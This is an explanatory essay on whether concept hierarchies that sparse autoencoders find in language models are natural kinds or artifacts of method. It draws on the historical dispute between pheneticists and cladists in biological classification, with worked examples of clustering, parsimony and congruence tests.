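# Concept Hierarchies Found in Neural Networks: Natural Kinds or Artifacts of Method?

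## What is a concept hierarchy in a neural network, and how could it be an artifact?

A concept hierarchy in a neural network is an arrangement of the network's internal features from general to specific. For example, food might be at the top, with potatoes under it and hash browns under potatoes. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network works by looking at its insides. Many recent reports of such hierarchies rely on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds another network's internal states from a few active features at a time.

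A researcher who uses an SAE must choose how many features it can have, how many can be active at once, and a rule for placing some features under others. Different choices can produce different hierarchies from the same network, which raises the question of how much of the hierarchy was already in the network. Biologists had a similar argument in the second half of the twentieth century about what makes a classification of organisms natural. Some of their tests can be applied to neural networks, but only by analogy.

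In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) define the relation between parent and child concepts. A parent is a more general property of the input than its child, the child falls within the parent's scope, and the presence of the child typically implies the presence of the parent. In their example, tennis is the parent of tennis racket and tennis serve. A racket is not a kind of tennis, so this relation is looser than "is a kind of". The definition also allows a child to have several parents, so a hierarchy need not be a tree.

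### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. The list at a given layer is a vector $x$, called the activation. Most entries in the list, called neurons, don't each stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

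Their explanation is that the network has more features than neurons, and that each feature has a direction in activation space, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. An activation is then roughly a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the idea with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline should activate features for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match and an event in England, while the many other features stay at zero. This sparsity makes it possible to recover the features from the vector.

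The SAE does the working backwards. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The top line is the encoder. Each of the $n$ rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a detector for one feature, and the ReLU function turns negative scores into zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The bottom line is the decoder, which produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that this feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The full set of $n$ features is the dictionary, and $n$ is its size. Training looks for the weights that make this loss small:

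$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity by adding up the strengths of all the active features and multiplying the total by a number $\lambda$. With a higher $\lambda$, fewer features fire and the reconstruction gets worse. Researchers usually report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active per input.

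The penalty has a side effect: it pulls every strength towards zero, including the ones the reconstruction needs. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and fix the number of active features outright:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is now the reconstruction error alone, and L0 is the $k$ the researcher chose.

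These equations don't determine what $n$ and $k$ should be. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features to the same layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a dictionary's width is a setting, distinct from the unknown number of features in the network. Good reconstruction doesn't show that $n$ and $k$ are right either. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation, but it would have no interesting structure.

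Sparsity also works against hierarchies in particular. A sentence about hash browns should activate the features for hash browns, potatoes and food, but the hash browns feature alone could represent all three meanings with fewer active features. The broader features may then fail to activate when the narrow one does, a failure that researchers call feature absorption.

### Feature splitting, 2023

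The best-known early sign of a hierarchy in SAEs came from varying the dictionary size $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer language model and noticed that similar features formed clusters, which contained more features in larger dictionaries. They called this feature splitting.

One of their examples concerns base64, a scheme for writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had a single base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such a string. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which the researchers worked out after noticing its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

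Laid side by side, the two smaller dictionaries look like a parent with three children, and the three do seem to cover between them the territory of the one. There is a compact formula for the ideal case in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026). If $\theta$ is the set of inputs on which the broad feature fires, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the narrow ones, then

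$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l.$$

Real splits are often messier. Bricken and colleagues followed features for mathematics and physics text from one dictionary to the next and found that some split and others merged. They described the structure as "more complex than a tree".

They guessed that an idealised set of features exists, which an unlimited dictionary would return and a small dictionary summarises. If so, enlarging the dictionary is like turning up the magnification on a microscope. That may well be right, but the one base64 feature and its three successors never appeared in the same dictionary. The language model was identical throughout, and only the dictionary size $n$ changed between the two levels.

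### Four ways to arrive at a hierarchy

One way to find a concept hierarchy is to compare dictionaries of different sizes. For each pair of features, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of their activations twice, first on the tokens where one feature fires and then on the tokens where the other does. They connected the two features if the larger value exceeded about 0.4. They sensibly chose this threshold to keep the graph small enough to look at while still showing some of the richness of the splitting, not to match any property of the network.

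It is also possible to stay within a single dictionary and link features that fire together. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call the usual criterion activation coverage. Feature $p$ counts as a parent of feature $c$ if

$$\frac{\#\{x : z_p(x) > 0 \ \text{and}\ z_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : z_c(x) > 0\}} > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. If a hash-brown feature fires on 1,000 tokens and a food feature is active on 970 of them, the coverage is 0.97. The weakness is easy to see: a feature that fires nearly everywhere covers nearly everything. Cao and colleagues found one that was active on a fifth of all test tokens and had no meaning they could make out, and by this criterion it was a perfect parent to most of the narrower features that did have one.

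A third approach measures the geometry of directions instead of firing patterns. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that the vector for a narrow concept should equal the vector for the broad concept plus a refinement at right angles to it, so that moving from bird to fish changes the kind of animal without changing the "animal" component. The test is whether the cosine between the broad concept's vector and the difference (narrow minus broad) is near zero.

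Finally, one can build the tree into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a top-level dictionary for broad concepts such as "dog" and separate small dictionaries beneath it for refinements such as breeds. According to *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), most designs of this kind allow each child only one parent.

### Four places a hierarchy can come from

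Suppose one of these methods, applied to a language model, produces the opening paragraph's hierarchy of food, then potatoes, then hash browns. At least four different things could explain this result.

The model could be organised that way. It would have an internal state for food that later layers use whenever the text concerns any food, including hash browns, and narrower states would add detail to it. An experimenter can check the consequences of this by intervening on the model. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) tests whether a parent feature's causal effects cover those of its children. It takes the tokens that any child feature makes more likely, measures the fraction that the parent also makes more likely, and compares this with the result for parents paired with randomly chosen lower-level features.

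Or the picture could reflect the statistics of the training data, with nothing in the model that handles "is a" as such. Texts about hash browns mention potatoes, and both turn up near other words about food. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out how far this alone can go. They start from WordNet, a database of English in which owl sits under bird and bird under animal, and from the observation that words closer together in it occur near each other more often. Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together and $P_i$, $P_j$ for their separate probabilities. The matrix

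$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

then depends, on average, only on the distance between the two words in the tree, and falls as that distance grows. For a regular binary tree they prove that the main axes of variation in such a matrix follow the branches from coarse to fine. In their example, after a first axis that doesn't separate branches at all, the next one separates plants from animals, and the following two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Larger branches come first because the part of the matrix that describes a tall subtree contains the part that describes a shorter one, so its largest eigenvalue is at least as big.

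The prediction holds in word2vec, an early method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence alone. It also holds, well above a baseline with shuffled words, for the output word vectors of Google's language model Gemma 2B. Nava and Wyart also find Park's right angles when they compute vectors from their fitted co-occurrence curve, without using a language model. The theory strictly covers only word2vec, and it is still unknown why a transformer should end up with the same geometry. Even so, the result means that we can't infer from the tree-like arrangement of Gemma's vectors that the model uses it as a hierarchy.

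Another problem with geometry is that closeness is symmetrical, so the closeness of food and potatoes does not show which belongs above the other in a hierarchy. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this in mathematics, where definitions determine which concept includes which (every group of a certain kind is a group, but not the reverse). The study used concept vectors, each the average activation on texts about one concept minus the average over all concepts. Distances between these vectors tracked distances in the true graph of inclusions, but the vectors carried no trace of which concept included which. Plain word statistics from the same texts captured the closeness as well or better, and once Gangloff subtracted what those statistics explained, the vectors' match with the graph disappeared. The models did contain information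 about inclusion, however. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on the activations, could identify whether a given object was an instance of a given structure, while the same probe failed on word statistics. A measurement that shows only closeness therefore can't establish a hierarchy in the model or rule one out.

If geometry shows only which features are close together, the hierarchy may come from the labels attached to them. A feature is a list of numbers, and a person or, often, another language model labels it after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Anyone who sees features labelled "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns" can arrange them by the meanings of the words, but the "food" feature may actually respond to restaurant menus and have no special connection with potatoes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that this happened in topic modelling,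 an older technique for sorting documents, where labels gave meaning to arbitrary clusters. A high interpretability score offers little protection against this problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for features from a fully trained SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that some SAEs trained on language models with random weights had label scores surprisingly close to those for a trained model.

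The remaining possibility is that the method produces the hierarchy. Perhaps a dictionary of 500 features has room only for food, one of 5,000 has potatoes and one of 50,000 has hash browns, so the three levels in the picture reflect the three dictionary sizes chosen for training. The rule for assigning parents could also be at fault. Cao and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on words to do with time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Activation coverage assigned it three children. Two were narrower time features, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It was included because the time feature was weakly active on those tokens, and the rule counts any activity above zero. The risk is even clearer when the SAE has a tree built in, because every feature below the top level must have a parent.

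Actual cases mix these sources, as the base64 features show. Bricken and colleagues traced the feature for digits to how the text had been split into tokens. Two digits in a row normally merge into a single token, so a token with one digit is a sign that the next token won't be a digit. This pattern is in the data, and the language model had also learned it, since the digit feature lowers the odds of another digit. Finding the distinction depended on the method, because it appeared with 4,096 features but not with 512. A person then had to read examples to label one feature "digits" and another "letters". Asking whether this hierarchy is real or an artifact therefore combines several questions, unless we specify which part we mean.

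### Working definitions

A natural classification groups things according to the order among them rather than the classifier's choices. In a neural network, a natural kind is a group in such a classification. Its members are features, or the inputs those features respond to, that belong together because of how the network is organised. Investigators using other tools and settings should therefore be able to find the same group.

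An artifact of method is a pattern that changes with the method while the model stays fixed, or that appears where the supposed structure is absent. One can test for the first by varying the SAE on the same model, and for the second by running an SAE on something that lacks the structure, such as scrambled data, and checking whether the hierarchy still appears.

Two dictionaries can differ without conflicting, as when a small one has food and a larger one has both food and hash browns. But if hash browns sits under potatoes in one dictionary, and under breakfast with no link to potatoes in another, at least one of those links is partly a product of the method. In Peng and colleagues' theory, much variation is harmless. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features, in sufficiently varied combinations. If so, no other exact description can use fewer features per input,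 and any exact description with a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. With a suitable level of sparsity, the theory also implies that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature will recover the most common ones first, and that parents which vanish as the dictionary grows should eventually return alongside their children as it grows further.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that feature splitting looks like a defect only if one assumes that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and none of these levels is the only real one. The working definition is meant to be neutral on whether there is a single true decomposition (philosophers have several competing accounts of natural kinds).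 It allows a network to have more than one natural hierarchy, provided that the network itself determines each one. Bricken and colleagues (2023) left open the more basic question of whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### What depends on the answer

People want hierarchies because dictionaries are too big to handle one feature at a time. According to Grandien and colleagues, steering a model (changing its behaviour by adjusting its features) without a hierarchy means finding and updating many separate concepts, while a hierarchy would allow one consistent edit to a parent and everything below it. An auditor could similarly monitor one broad feature instead of a hundred narrow ones.

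Both uses assume that the links hold inside the model. An engineer who relied on activation coverage to switch off the time feature and all its children would also switch off a feature for the names of American political parties. Absorption causes the opposite problem for an auditor. If a parent feature fails to fire on examples of some of its children, the auditor can wrongly conclude that the concept is absent. Joshi and colleagues draw on causal inference to explain that observing features fire together supports a claim about correlation, but a claim about control needs an intervention.

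Interventions can have little effect even when the hierarchy is true by definition. Gangloff had a model write about a mathematical concept while adding the vector for that concept's parent. In the smaller of the two models tested, this raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to 0.69 occurrences per hundred words. Adding the vector more strongly raised it to 0.73, and going beyond that made the text incoherent. A second language model, asked which of two texts was more about the parent, could not pick out the steered one.

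## What did pheneticists and cladists disagree about?

The idea that a natural classification shouldn't depend on the classifier's choices is much older than neural networks. Nineteenth-century naturalists distinguished natural systems from artificial ones. From the 1960s to the 1980s, biologists argued, often heatedly, over what "natural" should mean. Pheneticists wanted to group organisms by overall similarity, while cladists wanted to group them by common descent. Both camps drew their results as trees, and the two trees could group the same animals differently.

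### The older idea of a natural system

William Whewell, an English philosopher and professor of mineralogy, wrote at length about classification in the 1830s and 1840s. Ward explains in *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds* that Whewell called a system artificial if it relied on one or a few properties picked in advance. Linnaeus's system for plants was artificial in this sense, as Linnaeus admitted, because it depended so rigidly on their reproductive organs. The members of a natural class resemble one another in many ways, and the class exists before anyone names it. Whewell wanted to find such classes so that he could make true general statements about their members.

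*Some more of Whewell on classification* (2009), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, reprints Whewell's aphorisms on classification. The last one gives a test: "Natural arrangements, obtained from different sets of characters, must coincide with each other." A character is any way in which organisms vary, such as the number of petals or the shape of a seed. Suppose one botanist groups some plants by their flowers, and another ignores the flowers and gets the same groups from the seeds. The first botanist's decision to look at flowers can't explain the agreement. Biologists now call such agreement congruence and have since found ways to measure it.

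Whewell also considered listing all the characters and grouping organisms that share a majority of them. He thought nobody could carry this out, and preferred to treat some characters as more important than others, using their function in the organism as a guide. A century later, computers made the counting practical, at least for a large sample of characters.

The botanist John Gilmour had already proposed a different standard in the 1930s. *Obituary of John Scott Lennox Gilmour* (Walters 1989) calls his ideas on classification severely pragmatic. He held that a classification is natural to the extent that it is useful for many purposes, so knowing that something belongs to a group should let us infer as much as possible about it. Knowing only that an animal is a bird, we can predict feathers, eggs, a beak and a good deal about its skeleton, whereas knowing only that it is white lets us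 predict almost nothing else. *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account* (Dupré 1999) opens with a passage in which Gilmour dismisses "true relationship" as a bogey and writes that there are many kinds of relationship, including genealogical and morphological ones (morphology is the study of an organism's form).

The two standards will often favour the same groups, because characters that occur together also predict one another. But Whewell believed that natural classes were there to be discovered, while Gilmour judged a classification by how useful it was. By analogy, Whewell's standard would require different kinds of evidence about a neural network to produce the same hierarchy of features. A hierarchy could satisfy Gilmour's standard just by letting us predict a lot about the features in it, even if the network did not use the hierarchy.

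### How phenetics works

The microbiologist Peter Sneath became interested in classification in the 1950s while trying to work out how many species the bacterial genus *Chromobacterium* contained. He found very little logic in how taxonomists decided such things. The hardest problem was how much weight to give each attribute of an organism. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath (1986) recalls realizing on a London bus that all the weights should be equal, because an attribute seems important only when many others are correlated with it. A backbone, for example, seems important because so many other traits go with having one. If those traits are also in the data, they will already group the vertebrates together, and giving the backbone extra weight would count the same fact twice.

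The virologist Christopher Andrewes put Sneath in touch with Robert Sokal, who was working on bees and was "also mad enough to apply computers to taxonomy". Sokal and Sneath's 1963 book, *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*, became the main statement of phenetics. Numerical methods in taxonomy go back to the late nineteenth century, as Colwell points out in *Numerical taxonomy*, but the computer brought them wide attention.

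A pheneticist starts with a table that has a row for each organism or group and a column for each character. *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees* (Kranke, 2024) gives as a typical example Gary Schnell's 1970 study of gulls, which used 51 skeletal measurements. Pheneticists called the rows "operational taxonomic units" to avoid the evolutionary associations of a word like "species".

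The next step is to turn the table into a matrix that contains the similarity, or equivalently the distance, between every pair of rows. A simple choice of distance is

$$d_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lvert x_{ik} - x_{jk} \rvert$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the value of character $k$ in organism $i$ and $m$ is the number of characters. If every character is either 0 or 1, this is just the number of characters in which the two organisms differ. Measurements need rescaling first, or a character in millimetres would count for more than the same character in centimetres.

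Clustering then turns the matrix into groups. The computer joins the two closest organisms, treats them as a single group, and looks for the next closest pair. It therefore needs a rule for the distance between groups. Schnell used average linkage, also known as UPGMA, which takes the mean over all pairs with one member in each group:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} d_{ab}$$

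After $n-1$ joins, all $n$ organisms are in one group, so the procedure always produces a tree, whatever the data. A drawing of this tree is called a phenogram, and the position of each fork shows the distance at which two groups joined. Kranke stresses that pheneticists meant phenograms to represent only similarity.

### How cladistics works

Cladistics goes back to the entomologist Willi Hennig, who held that a classification should record the branching of lineages. It recognizes only clades, also called monophyletic groups, which consist of an ancestral species and all of its descendants. Some familiar groups don't qualify because they leave out some descendants. Fish are not a clade, because land vertebrates descend from fish. Reptiles in the everyday sense aren't one either, because crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards.

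Nobody can observe these ancestors, so cladists infer them from characters, and only some shared characters count as evidence. Within a group, a character state is ancestral if it arose before the group began to diverge, and derived if it arose later. Kranke's example is Greg Spicer's 1985 study of nine shrimp species. Two of them, *S. moorei* and *S. kargesi*, have a rounded appendage at the front, while the other seven have a two-lobed one. The rounded shape is derived, so it is evidence that the two species share an ancestor that the others lack. The two-lobed shape was already present in the ancestor of all nine, so cladists don't count it as evidence for grouping the seven together, whereas a pheneticist would count both resemblances.

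To tell which state is derived, cladists commonly look at an outgroup, a relative that branched off before the group began to diversify. If the outgroup also has the two-lobed shape, that shape is probably ancestral, though the outgroup may have changed too.

Characters can also contradict each other. Crocodiles, birds and mammals all have hearts with two separate ventricles, for example, but mammals acquired theirs independently. Cladists handle such conflicts with parsimony: they prefer the tree that requires the fewest changes of state. If $\ell_k(T)$ is the smallest number of changes in character $k$ that could produce the observed states on tree $T$, they look for the tree that minimizes

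$$L(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \ell_k(T).$$

Three species can be arranged in only three rooted trees with two-way forks, but ten species can be arranged in more than 34 million. Cladists therefore came to depend on computers as much as pheneticists did.

### Lizard, crocodile and bird

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the distance between lizard and crocodile is 4, between crocodile and bird 7, and between lizard and bird 9. Average linkage first joins the lizard and the crocodile, at 4. The bird's average distance to this pair is $(7+9)/2 = 8$, so it joins them at 8. The phenogram therefore groups the lizard with the crocodile, although the crocodile is more closely related to the bird.

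Ten characters are enough to produce these distances. In the table, 0 is the ancestral state, 1 is the derived state, and the frog is the outgroup.

| Number of characters | Frog | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lizard and the crocodile differ in four characters (the first three rows), the crocodile and the bird in seven (the last two rows), and the lizard and the bird in nine. The six characters in the last row could include feathers, wings and a toothless beak. The one character in the second row could be the complete division of the heart's ventricle into two.

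The other nine characters don't help a cladist group the animals, because each is derived in only one animal and requires one change on any tree. The heart requires one change if the crocodile and the bird inherited it from an ancestor that the lizard doesn't share, and two otherwise. The tree that pairs the crocodile with the bird therefore requires 10 changes, and the other two trees require 11 each. A cladist pairs the crocodile with the bird on the basis of one character out of ten, and in this case the grouping is correct.

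Clustering paired the wrong relatives because the bird's lineage changed so fast. Of the seven differences between crocodile and bird, six arose on the bird's side after the two lineages split. If only one had arisen on the bird's side, as on the crocodile's, the distance between crocodile and bird would have been 2 and the other two distances 4, and average linkage would have joined crocodile and bird. Average linkage recovers the order of descent reliably only when all lineages change at about the same rate.

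The distances 4, 7 and 9 can't show which of the three possible trees is correct, because they fit all three exactly if rates are allowed to vary. The outgroup provides the missing information about which states came first. Similarly, the distances between Gangloff's concept vectors didn't show which concept included which.

The phenogram is still accurate about similarity, since by this count a crocodile is more like a lizard than like a bird. It misleads only if someone reads it as a family tree.

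### The pheneticists' case

Sneath and Sokal thought it a mistake to base a general classification on ancestry, which nobody can observe. Reconstructing ancestry requires assumptions about how evolution works, and these may not hold for a particular lineage. Parsimony, for instance, works well only if the same change rarely happens twice. The reasoning may also be circular, because cladists want to use only traits that organisms share through common descent, but to identify those traits they seem to need the family tree they are trying to find.

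Phenetic results are repeatable, though, because anyone who applies the same algorithm to the same table gets the same phenogram. Kranke writes that Sneath and Sokal saw human judgement as the source of subjectivity in taxonomy and wanted different taxonomists to arrive independently at the same scheme. They didn't reject evolution. Sokal helped develop early numerical methods for inferring descent, but he regarded that as a separate job from classification.

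The pheneticists' groupings were also sometimes more useful. For example, someone guessing how much food an unfamiliar crocodile needs will do better to look at large lizards than at sparrows or ostriches, because crocodiles and lizards are both cold-blooded.

Repeatability is less of a virtue than it sounds, though. Two laboratories can get the same tree because they use the same table and program, while a third laboratory with an equally sensible table gets a different tree. Whewell wanted a much stronger kind of agreement, between different sets of characters.

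### The cladists' case

Cladists objected that overall similarity adds together resemblances with different causes. Crocodiles and birds have similar hearts because they share a recent common ancestor. Crocodiles and lizards both have teeth because both kept a very old trait. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim fast after prey. We can't tell from a single similarity score which of these causes produced a resemblance.

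The score also depends on which characters the pheneticist counts. If they remove four of the six bird characters, perhaps because they treat feathers, wings and the rest as one adaptation to flight, the distance between crocodile and bird falls from 7 to 3. The distance between lizard and crocodile stays at 4, so average linkage then joins the crocodile and the bird. Parsimony still favours the same tree by one step, now 6 against 7.

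A pheneticist would reply that we should use more characters, from all parts of the body. This helps, but there is no complete list of characters to sample from, and it isn't obvious whether a wing should count as one character or thirty. The result also depends on the linkage, which is the rule for measuring the distance between groups. In the original example, the bird joins the other two at 7 if we use the smallest distance, 9 if we use the largest and 8 if we use the average. With more species, the choice of linkage can also change which species are grouped together.

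Cladists also have to make choices, such as which outgroup to use and how to code the characters. The best tree in the example is only one step shorter than the next, so one misleading character could have produced a tie. Parsimony can also fail when lineages evolve at very different rates, since two fast-changing lineages may acquire the same states independently and look like close relatives. Kranke notes that the use of parsimony was questionable on biological and philosophical grounds, and that it appealed to systematists partly because they could define it mathematically.

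The cladists' best argument, I think the evidence suggests, concerns error rather than procedure.

Cladists made claims about evolutionary history, so fossils or DNA could later prove them wrong. It is harder to say what would prove a phenogram wrong, apart from an arithmetic error. Gilmour's standard gives a partial answer, because a phenogram that predicts new characters poorly has failed at its purpose.

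### Mayr's compromise

Pheneticists and cladists both opposed evolutionary taxonomy, the established approach, whose best-known defenders were the zoologists Ernst Mayr and George G. Simpson. Evolutionary taxonomists wanted classifications to reflect evolution, but relied on trained judgement to decide which characters mattered most. Mayr wanted a classification to reflect both the order in which lineages branched and how far they had diverged.

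Mayr therefore kept crocodiles with the other reptiles while accepting that they branched off with birds. In the example, the six changes in the bird's lineage would justify putting birds in a class of their own. This has some merit because those changes are real and a record of branching alone leaves them out.

Evolving Thoughts' *Two kinds of natural classification, and hybrid classifications* (2010) argues that such hybrids hinder inference. A reader who finds crocodiles grouped with lizards can't tell whether the reason is ancestry or resemblance, and may draw a conclusion that only the other reason would support. A feature hierarchy built partly from firing patterns and partly from the meanings of labels would have the same problem. The post also treats judgements of similarity as facts about the observer. That seems too strong, because it is a fact about the animals that birds have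 feathers and crocodiles don't. The observer only chooses which characters to compare and how to weight them.

### Cladistics without evolution

Until the mid-1970s, cladists usually took a cladogram, their tree diagram, to be an evolutionary tree. Kranke describes how Gareth Nelson challenged this in a widely circulated but unpublished manuscript, arguing that a cladogram shows only a pattern of characters. Niles Eldredge and Joel Cracraft developed the point by noting that one cladogram is compatible with several evolutionary trees. Two species side by side in a cladogram may both descend from an unknown third species, or one may descend from the other. These cases are hard to tell apart because descendants inherit all of an ancestor's novelties.

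Some cladists, known as pattern cladists, then stopped appealing to evolution in their method. They looked for characters that define nested groups, as feathered animals form a group within animals with backbones, and took this nesting as the classification. Mayr thought that a hierarchy recovered from characters alone would have no biological meaning. *On the Independence of Systematics* replies that Mayr must have seen some meaning in the pattern, because he thought it worth recovering.

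If a hierarchy of characters is to be evidence for common descent, the method used to find it should not assume common descent. This is a good reason to leave descent out, as pattern cladists did. But descent with modification explains why characters should form nested groups at all, and why derived characters matter more than ancestral ones. Without that explanation, pattern cladists had to take it as an axiom that nature is hierarchical.

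Like the pattern cladists, people who study SAEs with activation coverage look for nesting without relying on any account of how the features came about. The comparison is loose, because coverage has no counterpart to the distinction between ancestral and derived states, and it is an open question whether a network contains anything like descent.

### How the dispute ended

Histories of the dispute usually say that the cladists won. The philosopher David Hull gave this account in 1988, and Andrew Brower and Randall Schuh wrote in 2021 of a consensus that cladistics had compelling advantages. Kranke thinks both accounts leave out the most important development, which began outside taxonomy.

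In the 1960s, researchers in molecular evolution began using computers to build trees from proteins and other molecular data. Margaret Dayhoff and Richard Eck published the first in 1966, and Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash followed in 1967. None of these researchers had trained in taxonomy, and most were unaware of the quarrel. They wanted to know how lineages were related and had little interest in classifying them. Molecular data came to dominate the study of descent in the 1980s, and taxonomists took up the new methods quickly because many of them already worked with computers and numerical data.

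Molecular phylogenetics combined parts of both schools. On the main question, whether a tree should represent descent, its practitioners agree with the cladists. Cladograms are still used as evolutionary trees whose branch lengths carry no information, and textbooks still teach parsimony. But they also teach average linkage, the pheneticists' method, as a way to reconstruct descent. Schnell applied the same algorithm to gulls, and only the interpretation of the result has changed. Sneath and Sokal wrote in 1973 that the important difference between phenetic and cladistic analysis lay in the assumptions behind the methods and the conclusions drawn from them, because many of the algorithms were the same.

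The new interpretation assumes that the rate of gene substitution is more or less constant. A textbook by Masatoshi Nei and Sudhir Kumar, which Kranke quotes, says that average linkage can be used for molecular trees under that condition. If the rate is constant, the two largest distances among any three species should be equal. In the example they are 7 and 9, so the pairing of lizard and crocodile should not be read as ancestry.

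## How did biologists test whether a classification was natural?

Average linkage makes a tree out of any table of distances, which is how the lizard ended up beside the crocodile. The tree looks equally tidy whether or not its groups mean anything, so biologists needed other ways to check it. Between the 1960s and the 1990s they compared trees with the distances used to build them, with trees from other characters, with trees from shuffled characters, and with the known family histories of organisms they had made themselves. They seldom tested whether the relationships formed a tree at all, but the question became hard to avoid once they tried to fit bacteria onto the same tree as animals.

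### Fit to the distances

A phenogram simplifies the distances it comes from. Anyone who read the distances between the lizard, the crocodile and the bird back off their tree would get 8 for both of the bird's pairs, instead of 7 and 9. In 1962 Robert Sokal and James Rohlf proposed a measure of how well a tree preserves the original distances, the cophenetic correlation. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between organisms $i$ and $j$, and $c_{ij}$ for the height of the fork where they first join. The measure is the ordinary correlation between the two, taken over all pairs:

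$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \bar d)(c_{ij} - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \bar d)^2 \; \sum_{i<j} (c_{ij} - \bar c)^2}}$$

In the example, the distances are (4, 7, 9) and the heights are (4, 8, 8). Both lists have a mean of 6.67. Subtracting it leaves (−2.67, 0.33, 2.33) and (−2.67, 1.33, 1.33), so

$$r = \frac{7.11 + 0.44 + 3.11}{\sqrt{12.67 \times 10.67}} \approx 0.92.$$

PRIMER-e's *Cophenetic correlation*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives the usual interpretation of the coefficient: the closer it is to 1, the more accurately the tree represents the original similarities. By that standard, 0.92 is respectable. The tree that pairs the crocodile with the bird scores about −0.11, whatever the heights of its forks, so anyone choosing between the two trees by fit would reject the correct genealogy. This happens because the coefficient measures only how well a tree agrees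 with the distances, and the distances made the wrong animals look most closely related.

James Farris, a leading cladist, analysed the coefficient in a 1969 paper. The coefficient favours average linkage because, for a tree of a given shape, the correlation is highest when each fork sits at the mean distance between the groups it joins, which is where average linkage puts it. A high score is therefore partly due to the clustering method.

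### Congruence between sets of characters

The cophenetic correlation compares a tree with its own data. Whewell's test, that arrangements from different characters should coincide, is more demanding, and by the 1970s biologists could put a number on it. They divided the characters into two sets, built a tree from each, and counted the groups that appeared in both. A fully forked tree of $n$ species contains $n-2$ groups, leaving out single species and the whole collection, so a simple index is

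$$\text{consensus} = \frac{\text{number of groups found in both trees}}{n-2}.$$

Suppose classifying five plants, A to E, by their flowers gives the groups {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {D, E}, while classifying them by their seeds gives {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}. Two of the three groups match, so the consensus is 0.67.

Mary Mickevich used congruence in 1978 to compare the cladistic and phenetic schools. Studies in this debate compared classifications based on different kinds of characters, such as larval and adult characters, or anatomy and proteins. According to *Taxonomic Congruence* (Rohlf, Colless and Hart, 1983), Mickevich tried eight methods on nine data sets. She concluded that cladistic classifications changed less than phenetic ones when the characters changed. This seemed to give cladists an advantage on a criterion that pheneticists also accepted.

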